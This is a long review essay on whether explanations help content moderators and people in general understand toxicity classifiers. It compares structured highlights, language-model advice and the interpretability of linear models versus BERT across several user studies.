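In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help professional moderators, who might benefit less because they already know the rules. Each of 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation, which highlighted parts of the post and labelled their roles. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would label "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

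The general description made no difference to speed. The structured explanation saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, with no significant change in accuracy. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. All three had seen the structured explanations in their first round, when they were still getting used to the posts.

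After the experiment, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had used the general descriptions consistently, and most had looked at those only when in doubt. The structured explanations also made the moderators faster, but not more accurate.

The experiment used explanations based on human annotations rather than a model's output. Calabrese and colleagues made 10% of the posts harmless and gave another 10% wrong explanations, to imitate a model that is right 80% of the time. The best model available for producing such explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. The experiment also didn't include plain highlights, so it isn't clear whether the moderators benefited from the coloured words, the labels or both.

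Labels may also help with accuracy. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo (2025) tested seven displays on 100 people, including labels for a post's intent, labels for the group it mentions, the model's probabilities, and randomised versions. Intent labels significantly improved people's accuracy, to 12.9% above the machine classifiers'. People also rated these labels the most useful.

### Advice and context from language models

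A language model can produce persuasive arguments for the wrong decision. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied this by asking 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

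When the advice was wrong, people chose the right law 46% of the time with the single suggestion and 74% with the arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. If we take these figures at face value, the single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The arguments on both sides also took longer to use, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204 for the single suggestion. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

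Language models can also supply background knowledge that a moderator lacks. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), people from Indonesia and Germany judged Korean hate speech, and notes on the cultural context raised their accuracy from 22% to 61%. In the full system, three GPT-4o moderators judged 171 posts, and people then judged the 28 on which the models disagreed. People judged 75% of these posts correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The notes explained the post rather than the model's decision, and they gave information that highlighting the Korean words couldn't have.

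Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to pick out information that existing advice lacked. They asked 232 people to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic, and counted the majority verdict of a large pool of annotators as the right answer. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators as advice. With only this advice, people were right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. When they also saw the features of the conversation that the language model had picked out, their accuracy rose to 60.9%. When they saw predictions from a model trained to give the majority verdict directly instead of these features, their accuracy was 48.2%, although in theory the predictions contained the most useful information.

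This suggests that highlights could show a moderator the evidence against the network's prediction, such as a "never" that changes the meaning of a sentence or an insult the classifier overlooked. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, the highlights instead showed what had led the network to its prediction.

*MoMoE* (2025) uses GPT-4o to turn the votes of several moderation models into a short summary for moderators. A manual check of 120 summaries found that all accurately reflected the votes. This is good evidence that the summaries are faithful, but it doesn't show whether they improve moderators' decisions.

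Moderators may not read explanations closely enough for careful wording to help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict which students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of people shown it did not follow it. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But in 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

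### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. Researchers would first define the decision and assign a value to each outcome. They could then calculate three quantities:

$$\text{theoretical value} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$
$$\text{complementary value} = R_X - R_H$$
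$$\text{behavioural value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

$R_X$ is the average result for an ideal decision-maker who sees the comment, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average result for one who knows only how common each answer is. $R_H$ is the best average result possible using only people's unaided decisions. The two $B$ terms are real people's average results with and without the explanation.

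The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation. A highlight is calculated from the comment and the model's prediction, so an ideal reader could work out everything it shows from the comment alone. It is useful only because real readers overlook or misjudge things. The complementary value measures how much information they leave unused, and researchers can estimate it before testing any explanations on people.

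Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies this way. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly without help. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 0.10, but random highlights raised it by 0.07, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements had missed. Spotting an open insult is probably more like judging a product review than spotting a fake hotel review, because readers already know what the words mean.

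In Carton and colleagues' experiment, if each correct guess is worth 1 and each wrong one 0, the behavioural value of adding full highlights to a prediction is 0.524 − 0.525, or −0.001. For keywords it is −0.007. But a platform may not consider all mistakes equally bad. Let $t$ be the share of comments that are toxic, $c_m$ the cost of missing a toxic comment and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Using the change in error rates for people who saw highlights without a prediction, the average cost per comment changes by

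$$0.077\,t\,c_m - 0.046\,(1-t)\,c_f$$

When half the comments are toxic, highlights reduce the total harm from mistakes only if a false alarm is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed toxic comment. When 10% are toxic, highlights reduce it unless a missed toxic comment is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that people would make the same kinds of mistakes on a more typical mix of comments, which the experiment didn't test. If so, the same highlights could be worth using on one platform and harmful on another, even if they never make people better at recognising toxicity.

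## Whether people understand linear models better than neural ones

Logistic regression should have its biggest advantage when people are predicting what the classifier will do with a comment, rather than judging the comment themselves, since anyone with the list of weights can work out the score. In experiments, people were better at saying how a small change to the input would affect a linear model's output than a neural one's, and in one task they made better decisions with a linear model's highlights. But they were often poor at predicting even a linear model's output, and seeing its weights sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

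### Lipton's case against the usual ranking

Surveys still rank linear models among the most interpretable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), for example, puts them in its top group with decision trees and rule sets. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that whether linear models deserve this reputation depends on what "interpretable" means.

If understanding a model means being able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, people can't understand a linear model with thousands of features. Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to understand in this sense.

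If understanding a model requires every part of it to have a plain meaning, whether linear models are easier to understand depends on their features. A weight on "idiots" is easy to understand, but linear models often need features that are less natural than words to match a neural network's accuracy. For example, the logistic regression that almost equalled a neural network on Wikipedia attacks used short runs of characters. A model like that has no single weight for "idiots", only weights for pieces such as "idi", "dio" and "iot", and the first two also occur in "idiom".

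Even a weight on a meaningful feature can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Lipton accepts that linear models have a clear advantage in how they learn. Developers can prove that training will settle on a single solution, which they can't do for a deep network. This proof may reassure a developer who retrains the classifier every month, but it doesn't help a moderator understand one of its decisions.

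The argument for linear models is that they show each feature's contribution exactly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) makes this argument for linear regression, whose coefficients give the contributions directly, while methods such as LIME only approximate a complex model. Lipton argues that a linear model describes a relationship that holds for every input. A saliency map describes a neural network's behaviour around one input, and may look very different after a tiny change to that input.

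The objection about thousands of features is also weaker for a single comment, because absent words contribute nothing. A 20-word comment has at most 20 single words and 19 pairs, so with the intercept there are at most 40 numbers to add. BERT needs more than a billion multiplications for the same comment. Someone who wants to know how the linear model treats comments in general does face thousands of weights, but can sort them or look up the one for "gay", which isn't possible with BERT because it has no such list.

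Lipton is right that a linear formula doesn't guarantee understanding, but it does let people look up answers they can't get directly from a neural network. Experiments can test how well people use those answers.

### Working through small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people to do the models' calculations themselves. Each person used a logistic regression, a small neural network and a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The researchers trained the models on made-up data with two, three or five numerical inputs, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

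For logistic regression, people filled in a form that took them through the sum and the final formula to a "yes" or "no". For the neural network, they filled in the same kind of form for each unit. Then, in a "what if" question, one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

The table gives the share of correct answers from the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns.

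| Model | Original input | After a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Logistic regression's lead on the "what if" questions was significant. Its lead on the original inputs was borderline (p of about 0.05) before the researchers corrected for the 28 comparisons they had considered, and not significant afterward.

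The difference on the "what if" questions makes sense. In logistic regression, changing one input changes one product, and the total moves by the same amount. In a neural network, the change passes through units that may block it. In one example from Slack and colleagues, an input moves from −85 to −89. One number in the first layer rises from about 207 to 216, but every number in the next layer stays at zero, so the output doesn't change. This is hard to see without redoing the calculation.

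Still, people did not do very well with the linear model either. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, a score of 62% means only about a quarter knew it, compared with 7% for the neural network. Some people may have struggled with the arithmetic more than with the model, as the researchers acknowledge. People scored higher with the decision tree than with either, so a weighted sum is not the easiest kind of model to follow.

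The neural network in this experiment was tiny, yet some people took more than half an hour to work through it. Nobody could do the same for BERT, so people who want to predict its output have to rely on a simplified explanation or their own sense of the task, neither of which this experiment tested.

### How far a change moves the score

A weight in logistic regression describes a change in the log-odds, but people usually see the result as a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows why this causes problems. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1.61, so that raising the feature by one multiplies the odds by five. Someone with a risk of 0.10 would then move to about 0.36, and someone with a risk of 0.25 to about 0.63. The weight is the same for both, but only the second person crosses the 0.5 threshold.

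The researchers tested whether people could handle this by surveying AI staff at their own firm, JP Morgan. They analysed answers from 36 people, who saw the weights of models with just two features. In each of six scenarios, one input changed, and respondents had to predict whether the output would rise or fall and by roughly how much.

For comparison, everyone answered the same questions about a linearised version of each model. This version replaces the sigmoid curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

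$$p_{\text{linear}} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{5.2}\right)\right)$$

where $z$ is the model's total. Dividing a weight by 5.2 then gives the change in probability directly, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

People did well at identifying the direction of the change with both versions, and slightly better with the linearised one. Most also chose the right size of change for the linearised version, but few did for logistic regression, where "don't know" was the most common answer. The 95% confidence interval for this difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. Most people found neither version easier to use, while 13 found the linearised version easier and one found logistic regression easier.

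But the researchers didn't tell people what kind of models these were. Someone who multiplied the weight by the change would get the right answer for the linearised version and the wrong one for logistic regression. The study shows that people who see only the weights won't discover the sigmoid for themselves, even if they work in AI, but not that they would fail if someone explained it.

In the comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots", the invented weight for "idiots" was 2.1. In the linearised model, removing the word would lower the probability by 0.40, from 0.94 to 0.54. The true drop was 0.36, from 0.91 to 0.55, so the approximation works well here. It works less well at the extremes, because it turns probabilities below about 7% into 0 and those above about 93% into 1. Most comments on a news site are harmless, so many would score exactly 0.

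A toxicity classifier could avoid the problem more simply by showing the total instead of the probability. The total for this comment was 2.3, and the threshold is 0. Removing "idiots" leaves 0.2, which is still just above the threshold. The calculation is one subtraction with no approximation, but Dervovic and colleagues didn't test such a display.

### Seeing the weights but missing the mistake

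In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided the sigmoid by using linear regression to predict New York apartment prices. Across four experiments with 3,800 people, they varied only how they presented the model and kept its predictions the same. In the main experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't.

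The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were simple enough to remember.

When the model had eight features, people who saw its weights were worse at guessing its predictions than people who didn't. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but it appeared again in the second one, which had 750 new participants and lower apartment prices. The weight on the total number of rooms may have confused people. It was negative, to compensate for the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms, so an extra room seemed to make an apartment cheaper.

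The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In both experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

Showing the weights doesn't always cause this harm. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, the harm essentially disappeared when people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers' explanation is that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

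These experiments test whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights, which is the main advantage of a linear model. They don't compare linear models with neural ones, because both the visible and the hidden model were linear. The results for ordinary users were discouraging, but the weights did help the researchers, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see that the model put a large weight on bathrooms. A developer could similarly use the weight on "gay" to write harmless comments that a toxicity classifier would probably flag.

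### Highlights from a linear model and from BERT

The third experiment by Lai and colleagues is the most direct comparison on text of these experiments. It again used fake hotel reviews, with 480 people and ten highlighted words in each review. The words came from a linear SVM's weights, from BERT's attention weights, or from LIME's explanation of BERT. For each of these sources, half the people first went through a tutorial of ten examples with the same kind of highlights. Nobody saw the model's prediction while judging the reviews.

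People were most accurate when shown words highlighted by the SVM, less accurate with words from LIME, and least accurate with words from attention. All the differences were significant (p < 0.001), and the order was the same with and without the tutorial. BERT classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly and the SVM 86.3%, so the more accurate model gave people less useful highlights.

The attention highlights had no signs, so their poor result may have little to do with BERT. LIME's highlights were signed, like the SVM's, so that comparison is fairer. But LIME only approximates BERT, while the SVM's weights are exact. People may have done worse because BERT is harder to explain in ten words, or because LIME's explanations of it were poor. Showing people LIME's explanations of the SVM as well would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

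Another likely reason for the SVM's lead is that a linear model gives "Chicago" the same sign in every review, so people can learn that the word suggests a fake. How BERT uses a word depends on context, so people may not learn such a rule from its highlights. When Lai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had learned from examples of the SVM's highlights, seven were just memorising words or matching patterns. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." This person couldn't see why those words should matter, but a memorised list still works if the model treats each word consistently.

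The experiment measured whether people judged the reviews correctly, though, not whether they could predict the model's output. Someone could do fairly well by counting red and green words, without understanding either model.

### Learning to change the classifier's mind

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly, using the same kind of hotel reviews. Their 173 participants first guessed how a classifier had labelled a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the hotel. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

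Each person worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. The explanations appeared only with the training reviews. Two groups worked with a logistic regression model and five with BERT. In every group, people could see the classifier's confidence change as they typed.

Two of the BERT groups saw explanations from a linear model trained to predict BERT's labels on about 13,700 extra hotel reviews. It matched 88.2% of those labels. Both groups saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and one also saw the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

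| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Confidence drop in training | Confidence drop in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Linear imitation's highlights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
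| BERT | Linear imitation's highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The drops in confidence are in percentage points. No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about a classifier's output, and people guessed logistic regression's output no better than BERT's. This gives little support to the idea that people can easily simulate linear models, although about 30 reviews may be too few to learn from.

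Logistic regression's weights helped people edit the reviews while the highlights were visible, but most of the advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. The remaining gain of 3.0 points is borderline (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 6.0), and people didn't change the classifier's label significantly more often.

In the test, people who had seen explanations from LIME or integrated gradients, a saliency method, did not do significantly better than BERT's control group. People who had seen explanations from the linear imitation of BERT, including its word lists, did better by 14.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). They changed BERT's label on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group. Without the word lists, the imitation's advantage was smaller and uncertain.

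So people learned most about BERT from a model that imitated it but made a different prediction on about one review in eight. The imitation described BERT less exactly than a logistic regression's weights describe the regression, but it gave people general rules that they could apply to new reviews. LIME explained each review separately, so people had to work out for themselves what the explanations had in common.

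This result supports linear explanations more than linear models. A platform could keep using BERT to make decisions and train a linear model to imitate it, which would show developers the main patterns in BERT's decisions. Arora and colleagues didn't give anyone word lists for the logistic regression, so it isn't clear whether those would have helped as much, though they might well have helped more because they would have come from the model itself.

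### Guessing a classifier's verdict on familiar topics

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used film reviews and newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. Most people can tell a positive film review from a negative one, whereas fake hotel reviews fool nearly everyone. Crowdworkers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what a neural network had predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

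On the film reviews, people guessed the network's answer correctly 52% of the time with random highlights and 80–87% of the time with words from the explanation methods. When the network had wrongly called a positive review negative, people who saw ten random words guessed its answer only 36% of the time, presumably because many gave the answer they thought was right. Ten words from an explanation method raised this to 71–78%.

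The highlights failed to help people guess the network's prediction when it had learned a strange association. The network associated "quentin" and "clint" with good reviews and wrongly classified a review containing these names as positive. Most people who saw the names highlighted guessed that it had classified the review as negative. In a message from the atheism group, the network relied on words such as "thank", "mail" and "question", which were more common in the Christianity group. People guessed "atheism" because the text was clearly from that group. The highlights didn't show which class the network associated with each word.

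Nguyen also trained a logistic regression but didn't compare its highlights with the network's in the human experiment. The automatic tests slightly favoured the logistic regression. On average, deleting the most important 4.5% of the words in a film review changed its prediction, compared with 6.4% for the network. A short highlight may therefore capture a little more of what matters to a linear model, but these tests didn't measure whether people would understand it better.

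### Why the results differ

These experiments changed different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Experiment | Models | What the explanation covered | Features or words shown | Did people know the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Logistic regression, decision tree, neural network | The whole model | 2 to 5 | No |
| Dervovic and colleagues | Logistic regression and a linearised version | The whole model | 2 | No |
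| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Linear regression, weights visible or hidden | The whole model | 2 or 8 | Partly |
| Lai and colleagues | Linear SVM, BERT | One review at a time | 10 words | Barely |
| Arora and colleagues | Logistic regression, BERT | One review at a time, plus word lists for one group | Words shaded by importance | Barely |
| Nguyen | Neural network | One text at a time | 10 or 20 words | Yes, for film reviews |

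Only two studies, Slack et al. and Lai et al., found that people did better with a linear model than a neural one in a direct comparison. Slack et al. found this with models that had at most five inputs. The result may not hold for larger models, since going from two features to eight removed the benefit of visible weights in the apartment experiments. Lai et al. changed the explanation method along with the model, so the difference they found may not be due to the model alone.

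Whether an explanation covers one text or the whole model may matter as much as the type of model. A linear model is easy to explain as a whole because its largest weights give a list of the words that most affect its predictions. But developers can get a rough version of the same list for BERT by training a simpler model to imitate it.

### What carries over to toxic comments

Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model copies human judgements from tasks in which it can discover patterns people don't know. Spotting fake reviews is a discovery task. Toxicity detection is closer to copying, because the labels come from people. Lai and colleagues expect explanations in copying tasks to be useful mainly for finding bugs and biases, since people need little help with the task itself.

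The SVM's lead on hotel reviews probably won't carry over to moderators, because they don't need a highlight to know that "idiot" is an insult. Consistent with this, Carton and colleagues found that logistic regression's keywords and a neural network's phrases led to similar accuracy.

People may also find it easier to predict what a linear toxicity classifier will do, especially when it goes wrong. Anyone can guess how either model will label "You're an idiot" without an explanation. People would probably guess "non-toxic" for a harmless comment about a gay neighbour, as Nguyen's crowdworkers might have done, and would need to know the model's patterns of error to guess otherwise. If a logistic regression puts a large weight on "gay", a developer will see the word highlighted in many comments and can soon predict false alarms. BERT's behaviour is harder to learn from highlights, because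 its score for a word can depend on the rest of the sentence, as it did for "brown".

Slack and colleagues' "what if" question is close to what a commenter wants to know before posting again, such as whether the comment will pass without "idiots". With logistic regression, the platform can show the total score and each word's contribution, and the commenter can subtract the contribution of "idiots" from the total. With BERT, the commenter would have to run the edited comment through the model. A preview button that does this may be better for both models, since it gives the right answer without any arithmetic.

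The apartment experiments suggest that showing moderators too many numbers, such as a list of 40 contributions, might distract them from the "don't" in "Don't take the bait of the troll". Moderators may be harder to distract than the participants were, because they know insults better than most people know New York property prices. Still, asking them to judge the comment before they see the weights is easy, and a similar step prevented the problem in the apartment experiments.

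Understanding a classifier also makes it easier to fool. Arora and colleagues measured understanding by how well people could lower the classifier's confidence without changing the meaning of the text, which is what an abusive user wants to do. Lipton gives a similar example from credit scoring, where FICO uses logistic regression partly because it is interpretable, and borrowers can raise their scores without becoming more able to repay. A platform might reasonably show its developers the full list of weights but show each commenter only the words that mattered in their own comment.

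### Linear models whose features aren't words

A logistic regression no longer has to use words as features. Developers can pass a comment through a language model to get an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text, and then train a logistic regression on those numbers:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j e_j\Big)$$

where $e_j$ is the $j$th number in the embedding. The formula looks the same as before, and the weights still add up exactly to the total. But there is no weight for "idiots", only one for the 212th number in the list, and nobody can say in plain words what that number represents. This is an extreme case of Lipton's point about features that have lost their meaning.

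The individual weights don't even have a fixed value. Suppose a developer rotates all the embeddings, like turning a map without moving any of the towns on it, and rotates the weights to match. Every total stays the same, because

$$(R\mathbf{w}) \cdot (R\mathbf{e}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}$$

for any rotation $R$. The classifier gives every comment the same score as before, yet all its weights may be different. A large weight on the 212th number therefore doesn't identify anything in particular that the model cares about.

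In one case, the words get their weights back. Older embedding methods give each word a fixed vector, and a simple way to represent a comment is to average the vectors of its $n$ words. The total is then

$$b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_i = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$$

so each word has a fixed score, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, which anyone can look up. The only complication is that the score counts for less in a longer comment.

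This doesn't work for BERT or newer language models, because the vector for "idiots" depends on the words around it. Xiang and colleagues' neural model also scores its tokens with a linear step, but everything that makes the model hard to follow happens before that step, when the model computes each token's vector.

The experiments that favoured linear models used either a few plain numbers or separate words as inputs, so they give no reason to expect people to understand a logistic regression built on a language model's embeddings. Its developers would need LIME or a saliency method to highlight words in a comment, just as they would for BERT.
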